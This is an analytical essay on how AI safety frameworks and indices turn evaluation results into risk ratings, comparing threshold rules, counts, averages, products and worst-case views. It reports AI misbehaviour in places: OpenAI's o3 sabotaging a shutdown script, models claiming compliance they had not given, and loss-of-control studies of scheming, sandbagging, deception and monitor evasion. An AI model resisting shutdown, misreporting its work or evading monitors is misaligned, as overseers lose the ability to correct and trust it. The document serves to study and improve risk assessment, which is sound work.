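OpenAI's High level for hacking combines an OR with an AND. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm by either route and found that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently.

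It therefore used three tests. One was a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, another measured how reliably a model finds and exploits flaws in real web applications, and the third was a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model has to attack in several steps. In the December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI wrote that excelling on all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. As a formula:

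High → (excels on test 1 AND excels on test 2 AND excels on test 3)

The formula can clear a model but can never trigger anything, because even excellent results on all three tests do not show that the model is High. It is also lenient, since a poor result on any one test is enough to show that the model is not High.

GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight of the eleven cyber range scenarios. OpenAI's safety group and leadership reviewed the evidence and decided that the model was not consistent enough to be rated High.

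In February 2026 OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but treated it as High because "we cannot rule out the possibility". This moved the burden of proof from those who thought the model dangerous to those who thought it safe. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes High as a cautious stance that "canary thresholds", meaning early signs of danger, may trigger. Irregular, an outside security company that tested the model, found it "materially similar" to GPT-5.2-Codex, so the rating had changed more than the model had, at least on Irregular's tests.

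The card for GPT-5.5 Instant repeats the "necessary but not sufficient" sentence, and OpenAI treated that model as High too, although it failed three of thirteen cyber range scenarios. OpenAI explained that the model's results closely matched those of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which already had the rating. This does not outright contradict the sentence, because OpenAI did not say what score counts as excelling, and treating a model as High is different from finding that it is High. But the three-test rule no longer determined which safeguards a model got. That seems an improvement, because the rule would have let one weak result outweigh two alarming ones.

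By the time of Astra, OpenAI had retired two of the three tests because models had become too good at them. Under an AND rule, once every new model passes a test, the verdict depends only on the remaining tests.

### Either of two conditions

To be rated Critical, a model has to meet either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

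OpenAI did not require the supporting tests to agree. Its own experts had Astra attack a widely used browser, supervising it without offering ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. In Irregular's separate tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A conjunctive rule, which requires every test to be positive, would have blocked the rating because of Irregular's result.

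OpenAI was right not to let failed attacks outweigh successful ones. A successful attack proves that the model can do something, even if other attempts fail, perhaps only because the testers ran out of time or chose the wrong tools. This is a good reason to join capability tests with OR, so that passing any one of them is enough, provided that somebody checks the successes. Astra's perfect score on one public benchmark came partly from remembering old vulnerabilities, so OpenAI built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. The rating still required judgement, because the condition refers to "many" hardened systems and the company's experts reported on two.

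### Early warnings

Some triggers only start more testing. In version 2.0 of its safety framework, for example, Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations", each with an "alert threshold" to flag that a model might be close to a critical capability level. This is the level at which the company expects a risk of severe harm.

The current version (3.1) of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has tracked capability levels below the critical ones. According to a commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, they cover "significant but not severe" harm. Reaching one leads to a risk assessment and safeguards proportionate to the smaller harm.

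One tracked level bears directly on loss of control. It covers stealth, the ability to act without a monitor noticing, and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test. Because the two abilities share a level, the company has to combine their test results into a single verdict. An AND rule would suit a decision about whether the model can already escape supervision, since the model would probably need to know both when someone is watching and how to hide. An OR rule is better for an early warning, because the company would only have to do an assessment in response.

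Google DeepMind has changed its approach to misalignment risk several times. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework defined two levels of "instrumental reasoning", which concerns a model's ability to undermine human control. A model reached the first level when this ability appeared, and the company would respond with automated monitoring. It reached the second when automated monitoring was no longer adequate. The levels worked as if-then rules, and the second included a measure of oversight. In the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind called its misalignment levels exploratory and attached no "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to them, so a developer could measure a model against them without committing to act on the result.

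### Counting

OpenAI's biology rating for Astra looks like a *k*-of-*n* rule. The company ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with a threshold based on the performance of human experts. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated each score with refusals counted as successes:

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
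| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Faults in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Faults in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the four adjusted scores are above their thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution. Without the adjustment, two of the four scores would be above their thresholds. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and the test on unpublished protocols because they may now be too easy for models. Without those tests, one of the two remaining scores would be above its threshold.

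OpenAI does not seem to require a fixed number of passes for a High rating. GPT-5.5 Instant was above the expert baseline on only two of the four tests, one of them only after the adjustment for refusals, and OpenAI also treated it as High. For Critical, Astra passed none of four newer tests of biological design. It would fall short under any choice of *k*, so the result does not show how many passes OpenAI would require. OpenAI says most of the thresholds on these newer tests are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

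The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, uses counting for loss of control itself. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow the method by which intelligence agencies watch for signs of an attack. They list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation) and drift, a gradual loss of alignment during use. The indicators feed a scale of warning levels:

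| Level | Marks of the level |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators observed only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across incidents; two or more indicators in the same system or context; indicators growing more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; behaviour that undermines safety mechanisms |
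| 5 | Control fundamentally compromised, corrective measures failing and harm at scale |

A count of three makes sense only if the indicators are separate, and several overlap under the institute's definitions. Scheming includes planning to preserve objectives across updates, and self-preserving behaviour includes preserving goals when someone tries to modify them. Deception covers any systematic misleading of people. A model that lied to its developers to keep its goals through an update would show all three indicators in a single act and reach the count for level 4. Another analyst might record the same act only as scheming, which is one indicator.

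Counting also gives every indicator the same weight. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify insecure code from AI coding assistants as goal misgeneralisation, because the assistant completes the program without making it safe. Insecure code therefore adds as much to the count as a model copying itself to an outside server. A count needs a time limit too, because a "single case" might mean one conversation or a year of use by millions of people. Over a year, almost any widely used model could show three indicators.

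The levels can conflict. In an experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3, since superseded, sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. Some models in the wider study claimed to have complied when they had not. A model that did both would combine self-preservation with deception, which fits level 3, but would do so in a controlled test, which fits level 1. The institute joins many of its criteria with "and/or", so it is unclear how many a level requires. If one is enough, a single incident with measurable harm means level 4. If all are necessary, three converging indicators have little effect until incidents are widespread.

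The institute wants the levels to prompt proportionate safeguards, but the scale does not specify an action for each level, so it is not yet a set of triggers. It is most useful as a shared vocabulary for reporting incidents. Anyone who wanted to halt a system once three indicators had been counted would first have to merge the indicators that overlap and set the period for counting them. The team warns that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale.

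### The law

Lawmakers have mostly let developers write their own decision rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Most of the frameworks they studied use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. Such wording is hard to violate, so the law gives developers a reason to avoid precise triggers. An if-then pair that specifies both numbers would be easy to enforce, and it would expose the company that wrote it to the most risk of a fine.

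The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about the decision rule. Developers of models that pose systemic risks can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control. A signatory may go ahead only if it finds each identified risk, and the overall risk, acceptable with a safety margin. This is a disjunctive rule for stopping across risks, like the NRC's.

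Signatories have more freedom in how they assess a single risk. They sort models into measurable tiers, which they must define by capabilities and may supplement with propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. The chapter lists propensities and the level of human oversight among the sources of risk to consider, but signatories do not have to use either to define a tier. One signatory could put Model C in its lowest tier because the model's capability score is 0.2, while another that included oversight could put it near the top. Both could comply with the code if they justified their choice.

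## Composite scores: averages, products and weights

A threshold rule doesn't account for how far a reading is past the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, capability scores of 0.61 and 0.99 set off the same alarm, and 0.59 sets off none. A composite score keeps this information and lets a developer rank models, but the developer has to decide how much of one kind of danger equals a given amount of another.

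### Steps in building a score

Economists have long used composite scores to compare countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides building a score into ten steps, from defining what it should measure to displaying the result. For AI surrogates, the most important choices are whether a higher value of each surrogate means more or less risk, what common scale to put them on, how to weight them and which formula to combine them with. Unlike a ranking of countries, a score that triggers action also needs a threshold.

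Every measure in a composite score has to be set up so that a higher value means more danger, but it can be unclear which direction is more dangerous. One task in Huang and colleagues' loss-of-control score counts how often a model asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. They treat this as curiosity, a drive to explore beyond the assigned task, so a model that asks more often is scored as more dangerous. A developer could reasonably want the opposite scoring, because a model that checks before acting is easier to supervise.

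Surrogates are also measured in different units, such as challenges solved or misbehaviour missed. The min-max method, a common way to put them on one scale, gives the lowest value 0 and the highest 1 and spaces the rest in proportion. This is a drawback for a trigger, because each model's score depends on the other models in the comparison. Suppose three models solve 10, 20 and 30 of 100 hacking challenges, and so score 0, 0.5 and 1. If a fourth model solves 90, the third model's score drops from 1 to 0.25, although it hacks as well as before, and an alarm set at 0.6 no longer fires for it. Another method in the handbook avoids this by measuring the distance from a fixed reference point. For an AI surrogate, the natural reference would be the level at which the developer expects serious harm.

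Changing the underlying tests also changes the scale. Globaïa's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* describes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used capability score made of ten benchmarks in four groups. Agentic work and general knowledge count for 30% each, and coding and scientific reasoning for 20% each. Artificial Analysis revises the tests periodically, as it did in September 2026, and re-scores all older models. Re-scoring keeps models comparable with each other, but a safety policy's limit of 50 on the index would mean something different after every revision.

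The weights are the most disputed choice. Experts can set them by each distributing a budget of points among the indicators, or by comparing the indicators in pairs. The OECD handbook applies several weighting methods to an index of technological achievement covering 23 countries. South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights and second with weights from paired comparisons, which give two of the eight indicators, technology exports and university enrolment, more than 20% each.

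Equal weights are a choice too, and the handbook warns that they can hide a lack of evidence for any weights. They can also unintentionally give more weight to groups that contain more surrogates. Huang and colleagues measure 13 aspects of behaviour, of which five concern motive, three capability and five evasion of monitoring. A plain average of all 13 would give capability 23% of the weight and the other two groups 38% each, so the team averages within each group first.

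Nested weights can leave a component with almost no effect on the total score. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) scores AI companies on how they look for risks, which counts for 25% of a larger total. The search for unknown risks counts for 20% of that part, outside testers for 30% of the search, and those testers' expertise for 33% of the outside testing. Expertise therefore makes up 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.33, or about 0.5%, of the total. All five companies in the table scored zero on it, which barely lowered their totals. Each percentage looks reasonable by itself, but probably no one would have chosen 0.5% directly.

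### Weights as rates of exchange

The OECD handbook stresses that the weights in a weighted average determine how much of a change in one measure offsets a change in another, although people usually think of weights as measures of importance. With equal weights, a rise of 0.1 in capability and a fall of 0.1 in oversight failure leave the score unchanged. An expert who calls the two "equally important" may never have considered whether that trade-off is acceptable.

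In the running example, the equal-weight average ranks Model B as the most dangerous. If the weight on capability varies and the other two surrogates split the rest equally, Model A, the highly capable and well-supervised one, ranks first when capability's weight is above about 47%, and Model C ranks first when it is below about 14%. No set of positive weights ranks Model D first, because Model B scores higher on all three surrogates. People who disagree about which of A, B and C is most dangerous can therefore have the same disagreement over the weights.

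### Averages and products

The main alternative to an average is a product. The table below gives both for the four invented models, along with a third score based on safety, measured as 1 minus each reading. The third score is 1 minus the product of the three safety values.

| Model | Average | Product | Reversed product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.018 | 0.93 |
| B (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.88 |
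| C (0.2, 0.2, 0.9) | 0.43 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| D (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.66 |

The average gives the order B, C, A, D from most to least dangerous. The product gives B, C, D, A, and the reversed product gives C, A, B, D.

The handbook recommends geometric means to people who want to limit compensation, where a good value on one surrogate offsets a bad value on another. A geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* values. The handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6, so the first country's one high score no longer makes up for its three low ones. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index from an average to a geometric mean in 2010 for this reason.

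That advice applies only when high values are good. When high values mean danger, multiplication makes compensation stronger, because one low reading pulls the product down. Model A's propensity of 0.1 cuts its product to a tenth of what it would be with a propensity of 1. A developer who copied the handbook's formula without noticing that the scales run the other way would get the opposite of the intended effect. The reversed product has the property the handbook describes, since one very bad reading pushes it close to 1. An average gives the same ranking whichever way the scales run.

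Multiplying danger values resembles a conjunctive rule, because the result is high only if every reading is high, while multiplying safety values resembles a disjunctive rule. Which product suits loss of control depends on whether harm requires all three of capability, propensity and oversight failure.

Weights also work differently in a product. Doubling every capability score doubles every product without changing the ranking, so a developer who wants capability to count for more has to raise it to a power greater than one. A product would almost never reach a threshold of 0.6 that was set for an average, because three readings of 0.6 multiply to only 0.216. Taking the cube root of the product restores the original scale without changing the ranking.

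### When Model A belongs below Model D

The product ranks Model A as the least dangerous of the four, below Model D, which has a third of A's capability. This ranking is correct only if A's propensity multiplied by its oversight failure is less than a third of D's. D's result is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so A's must be below 0.03. A's readings give 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

The margin is narrow. A would rank above D if its true propensity were above 0.15 instead of 0.1, or its true oversight failure above 0.3 instead of 0.2. Suppose the reading of 0.1 came from 10 bad actions in 100 test runs. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.17, so the testers could not rule out that A ranks above D, even if they knew D's values exactly. More runs would narrow the interval but would not help if Model A behaved well only because it recognised the test.

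The oversight reading also has to apply when the model actually misbehaves. Testers might stage misbehaviour and find that the monitor misses 20% of it. But if Model A's real misbehaviour occurs only when it expects to go undetected, the monitor may miss nearly all of it. The product would then be close to 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09, five times the figure in the table and second only to Model B's.

Finally, a product needs scales with a true zero, where a score of zero means none of what is being measured. If the propensity test understated every model's propensity by 0.1, correcting the scores would make the products for A and D tie at 0.036. The averages would all rise by about 0.03 and keep their order. Many AI tests lack a true zero. On four-option multiple-choice questions, for instance, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% right. Averages, on the other hand, need common units.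 Halving every capability score can change the ranking by average but never by product.

### Why ranked categories cannot be multiplied

Some assessments produce only ordered categories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives AI companies letter grades in several domains, and no company got better than C− for existential safety. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sort signs of lost control into levels from 0 to 5. Level 4 is worse than level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 4 to 5 may be far larger than the step from 1 to 2.

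Calculating with such labels can produce a ranking that depends only on the numbering. Suppose assessors number low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3. One system is high on capability and low on oversight failure, and another is medium on both. Their products are 3 and 4, so the second system looks more dangerous. If the assessors instead use 1, 2 and 5, which keeps the same order, the products are 5 and 4, so the first system looks more dangerous. Averages have the same problem, because the systems tie under the first numbering but the first system looks more dangerous under the second numbering.

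Engineers have made the mistake of multiplying ranks, using a formula much like capability × propensity × oversight failure. In failure mode and effects analysis, they rate each possible fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings to get a "risk priority number". *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) objects that multiplication isn't defined for ranks. The severity scale is also a problem because it combines four kinds of effect, from annoyance to the failure of a safety function.

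The best-known criticism concerns risk matrices, tables that turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, pointed out that national and international standards had encouraged their use although little research had checked whether they improve decisions. According to Julian Talbot's (2018) summary of Cox's objections, a matrix can reliably compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards and can give the same rating to very different risks. It can also lead to decisions that are worse than random when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe.

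A matrix can do worse than chance. Suppose, as an invented example, that the true danger of an AI model is its capability times its propensity, and that developers train more capable models more carefully, so that the two readings always add up to 0.75. Assessors call a reading high if it is above 0.5. A model with a capability of 0.4 and a propensity of 0.35 is low on both, so it gets a lower priority than a model with readings of 0.6 and 0.15, which is high on capability. But the first model is more dangerous, because its product is 0.14 and the second model's is 0.09. On these assumptions, every model that is low on both readings is more dangerous than every model that is high on one, so the matrix gets every comparison between the two groups wrong, while a coin toss would get about half of them right.

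Logical rules don't have this problem, because they depend only on whether a reading is past its threshold. An assessor who has only ranks can still use AND, OR or a count, but averages and products are suitable only for quantities with meaningful distances between values.

### A product tested against simulated failures

Huang and colleagues score each of their 29 tasks from 0 to 1. They average the tasks for each of the 13 aspects, and then average the aspects within three factors:

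| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive (M) | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety) |
| Harm-enabling capability (C) | Autonomy, hacking, and knowledge and skills relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
| Monitoring evasion (E) | Situational awareness, sandbagging (hiding an ability on purpose), deception, persuasion and sabotage |

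The loss-of-control score is M × C × E. The team multiplies because it believes that harm requires all three factors.

The models' scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, which the team describes as below a substantial level. That description could mislead, because multiplying fractions below 1 gives a result smaller than any of them. The cube roots of the scores run from about 0.39 to 0.55, which seems much less reassuring. The team also gives no score at which control would be in danger.

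The team drew its 400 test cases from 20 simulated scenarios covering four kinds of model behavior: expanding their own abilities without permission, undermining competing programs, pursuing hidden goals, and working with other AI systems to get around restrictions. The correlation of 0.84 between the models' scores and their average failure rates comes from only 13 models, so an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 0.95. Across that range, the score would account for between 29% and 90% of the variation in failure rates. The interval is probably too narrow because it treats the models as independent, although five of the 13 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

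The lower correlation of 0.57 is for individual models on individual scenarios. It is based on 260 pairs of a model and a scenario, and corresponds to about a third of the variation. For each pair, the team used a score made only from the aspects relevant to the scenario. Within the four groups, the correlation ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. The score is therefore better at identifying which models fail most than at predicting where a particular model will fail.

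The test is easier than a real forecast for two reasons. First, the team built every scenario from aspects it had already scored, taking one from each factor, such as power-seeking, autonomy and sabotage. The test therefore could not reveal a route to loss of control that the 13 aspects leave out. Second, some scenarios steered the model towards the bad motive, for example by presenting safety constraints as an unnecessary burden on its abilities. Failures in those scenarios partly measure how readily the model goes along with a suggestion.

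The results also do not show that multiplying the factors was the right choice, because Huang and colleagues do not report how well a sum of the factors, or any single factor, would have predicted failures. Monitoring evasion alone might have predicted them nearly as well, since it varied most between models and is part of the definition of failure. Products and averages also tend to rank models in much the same order when readings vary only moderately. The correlation is evidence for tracking these three factors, but justifying the formula would require comparing it with simpler scores.

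The separate parts of the score were useful on their own. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 32% of the cases. The team retrained it on the three motives for which it had scored above 0.3, and its failure rate fell to 25%. Training on all five motives reduced failures by the same amount but did more damage to the model's general abilities. Its average on five standard benchmarks fell from 86.2 to 83.5, compared with 85.7 after training on three motives. Telling the monitor which forms of evasion the model was best at reduced failures from 32% to 30% without retraining, and combining this with the three-motive retraining reduced them to 22%. The overall score alone could not have shown the team which motives to train on. Two other models, Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5, had similar overall scores from very different combinations of factors.

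### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, publishes a Risk Index for models from 15 developers in four areas: hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model has a Capability Score, which raises its index, and a Safety Score, which lowers it, in each area. The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. In the year to that report, the highest index reached by any model to date rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for hacking and 17% for chemical risks.

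These figures track a record high, which never falls and which a single new model can raise. The GPT and Claude families stayed low in all four areas over the same year, while the loss-of-control index of xAI's Grok models climbed sharply. Judging whether typical models were becoming more dangerous would also require the median.

A 50% rise in an index does not mean that loss of control is 50% more likely. The percentage depends on where the scale starts. A rise from 20 to 30 is 50%, but if every score were 20 points higher, the same change would be from 40 to 50, or 25%. What the index measures also depends on which tests it includes. Concordia treats honesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities and intentions. Honesty is a sensible surrogate, but it measures propensity and gives little information about whether anyone could stop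 the model.

Concordia also uses a comparison that needs no weights. Its "Risk Pareto Frontier" contains every model for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. In the running example, A, B and C are on the frontier. D is not, because B is more dangerous on all three surrogates, so any score that rises with each surrogate must rank B above D. Every other comparison between the four models depends on the formula. A frontier is a useful check on a composite score, but it becomes less informative as surrogates are added. With 13 aspects, nearly every model would probably be on the frontier, because almost every model is likely to be worst on some aspect or to have an unusual combination of scores.

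### Stated weight and real influence

Even in a plain average, a surrogate's weight can be a poor guide to how much it affects the ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the example of a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, weighted equally. Suppose the three scores are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the other two each have a variance of 1. The paper's formula for uncorrelated indicators then attributes 78% of the variation in the overall rating to publications and 11% each to teaching and administration. (The paper's worked example gives 1.6% for the last two, apparently a slip.) Staff who publish little will therefore tend to rank low even if they teach well.

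Giving all three scores the same variance solves only part of the problem. If teaching and administration scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.7, each is almost three times as influential as publications. The dean's equal weights therefore do not ensure equal influence, and correcting for related surrogates is a separate task.

Paruolo and colleagues measure an indicator's influence by how much less the overall score would vary, on average, if that indicator were held fixed. They applied this measure to six published indices. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the stated weights ran from 11% for school enrolment to 33% for income and life expectancy, but the four indicators had about equal influence because countries that do well on one tend to do well on all. The team calls these weights "little more than cosmetic". In an index of sustainability, two components had the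 same weight, but holding one fixed would have reduced the variation by 67%, while holding the other fixed would have reduced it by only 9%. Some components of that index tended to rise as others fell, so they partly cancelled out.

The same thing happens in the running example. Capability has a third of the weight in the average, but its squared correlation with the average across the four models is only 0.02, compared with 0.17 for propensity and 0.19 for oversight failure. At most one of the two models with above-average capability, A and B, also has above-average oversight failure, and the least capable model has by far the worst oversight. A developer who used this average would believe capability counted for a third of the result, when the ranking hardly followed it. Four invented models are too few for a general conclusion, but the calculation is easy to repeat on real ones.

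Huang and colleagues' score probably has the same imbalance. Scores for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability range only from 0.58 to 0.74 across the models, while scores for autonomy and hacking vary considerably more. All three have equal weight within the capability factor, but the first accounts for much less of the difference between models.

Changing the weights may not restore the intended balance. For five of the indices, Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each component its stated importance. Four of the five needed at least one negative weight. In a risk score, a negative weight would make a model look safer as one of its readings got worse.

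A component's influence on the ranking also depends on which models have been tested so far. If every current model scored near zero on sabotage, sabotage would have little effect on the ranking, even with a large weight. A developer who dropped the sabotage test for that reason would have no sabotage score for the first model that was good at it.

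## How merging hides a dangerous value

Model C in the running example has an oversight failure of 0.9, which means hardly anyone would notice if it misbehaved. Yet its equal-weight average is only 0.43, so a developer who halts every model with an average above 0.45 would let it continue. Masking is when a dangerous value on one surrogate doesn't show in the merged result, as happens here. It results from compensation, in which good values offset a bad one, and every average allows this.

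### Why heavier weights do not prevent masking

Lonkar (2026) proves in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that giving the most important surrogate more weight can never be enough to stop a composite score from hiding a dangerous value. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements. Such software can get nearly every character right and still turn 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. The proof uses quality scores, but it works equally well for danger scores.

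Any weighted average of two or more surrogates, with positive weights that add up to 1, can make one system look safer than another even though it is worse on the surrogate that matters most. Suppose that surrogate has weight *w*. If system X has the worst possible value, 1, on it and 0 on all the others, X's average is *w*. If system Y has the same value *b* on every surrogate, Y's average is *b*. Because *w* is less than 1, *b* can lie between *w* and 1, which gives X the lower average.

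With three equal weights, *b* could be 0.4, and the averages would be 0.33 for X and 0.40 for Y. Even if the critical surrogate had a weight of 0.9, a *b* of 0.95 would reverse the order. A heavier weight on the critical surrogate narrows the range of *b* values that cause a reversal, but only by making the other surrogates almost irrelevant.

Alarm thresholds have the same problem. If all the other readings are zero, a surrogate at its maximum sets off the alarm only if its weight is at least as large as the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, no more than one surrogate can have that much weight. For each of three surrogates to be able to set off the alarm alone, a developer would have to lower the threshold to a third, and the alarm would then also go off for a model that reads 0.34 on everything, which is barely worse than Model D. Adding surrogates reduces the weight of each one further.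 In a plain average of 13 surrogates, one at its maximum adds less than 0.08 to the score.

Lonkar still considers composite scores useful for ranking systems that have already met a separate limit on each critical kind of error. The score should not decide whether a system meets those limits.

Multiplying values can also hide differences between them. In the score that Huang and colleagues use, a motive of 0.2 with an evasion of 0.8 counts the same as a motive of 0.8 with an evasion of 0.2.

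### Geometric means and direction

A geometric mean, like a product, gives a different result depending on whether the readings measure danger or safety. The table shows the size of the difference for the four invented models. Each model's safety values are 1 minus its readings, and its reversed geometric mean is 1 minus the geometric mean of those values, which makes it a danger score again.

| Model | Geometric mean of danger scores | Average | Reversed geometric mean | Highest reading |
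|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.9 |
| B (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| C (0.2, 0.2, 0.9) | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| D (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

The geometric mean of Model C's danger scores is 0.33, which looks mild. Its safety values are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, which average 0.57 but have a geometric mean of only 0.40 because the 0.1 pulls it down. Model A's safety values average 0.60 and have a geometric mean of 0.42, while Model D's are 0.70 by either method. By geometric mean, Model A therefore looks slightly safer than Model D on danger scores (0.26 against 0.30) but far less safe on safety values (0.42 against 0.70).

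This pattern is general because a geometric mean is never higher than the average of the same numbers, and equals it only when the numbers are all the same. For any model with uneven readings, the geometric mean of danger scores is therefore more reassuring than the average, and the reversed version is more alarming.

The INFORM index rates 191 countries by their risk of humanitarian crisis, using scores from 0 to 10 where higher is worse. Joint Research Centre (2015) explains that an ordinary average of the scores for natural hazards, such as floods, and human hazards, such as war, is high only if both are high, but a country with one serious hazard is already badly exposed. The index's designers therefore reverse the scores, rescale them to run from 1 to 10, take the geometric mean, rescale the result to run from 0 to 10 and reverse it again.

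Suppose a country scores 9 for natural hazards and 1 for human hazards. Its average is 5, which would count as high in the index's 2016 bands for hazard and exposure. The geometric mean is 3, which would count as medium, and INFORM's procedure gives 6.5, which would count as very high. The rescaling keeps zeros out of the multiplication. Without it, a country with the worst possible score on one hazard would get 10 overall, even if it had no other hazard. The rescaling lowers that country's score to 7.6.

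In *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024) approve of the reversal and find that the index's scores and risk classes change little under some other formulas. This suggests that the choice of formula matters mainly for countries with very uneven profiles. Models A and C also have very uneven profiles.

### Choosing how much to compensate

Averages and geometric means belong to one family, the power means:

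M = ((x₁^*p* + x₂^*p* + … + xₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

In a power mean, an exponent *p* of 1 gives the ordinary average, and as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. As *p* falls further, the lowest value gains influence and the result approaches the minimum. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, used power means to measure how general GPT-5's abilities were. Across ten abilities, on scales where higher is better, GPT-5 scored 58% by the average, 16% by the geometric mean and 0% with an exponent of −1. The average hid its score of zero on storing long-term memories.

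The 16% figure depends on the size of a constant that Fourati chose. Any geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaced the zero with a tiny constant. A constant 10,000 times larger would have raised the result to about 40%. A developer who took the geometric mean of safety values would have the same problem whenever a monitor caught nothing and so scored zero.

For danger scores, an exponent above 1 avoids both the reversal and the trouble with zeros. With *p* = 2, Models A and C both score about 0.54, B scores 0.50 and D scores 0.30. As *p* rises further, the result approaches the highest reading. Using the highest reading itself is the strictest choice, because low readings on other surrogates cannot offset it.

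However, an alarm on the highest reading is the same as a disjunctive rule with one threshold for all surrogates, so it raises as many false alarms. Using the highest reading as the composite score also makes Model A look the same as a model with 0.9 on every surrogate.

### A public index with a worst-case view

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, which readers can switch between an average and a worst case. The index scores 18 models from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. It uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, grouped under the four risks in the EU's code of practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

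The team tests each item in four altered forms, such as a paraphrase or a follow-up asking the model to reconsider. It also places the item in a simulated work setting, with background documents and some pressure to finish the task. It uses the original wording only for comparison, because models may have seen it in training. The average view counts all altered versions, while the worst-case view counts only the lowest score on each item.

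Every model scores lower in the worst-case view. The drop ranges from 14.8 points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 36.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Three models that are almost tied on average turn out to be quite different:

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |

Some of the drop is inevitable, because the lowest of several scores is almost always below their average. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each of five versions safely, it would answer all five safely only 59% of the time. A large drop is therefore weak evidence of a hidden flaw. Comparing the drops of models with equal averages is more informative.

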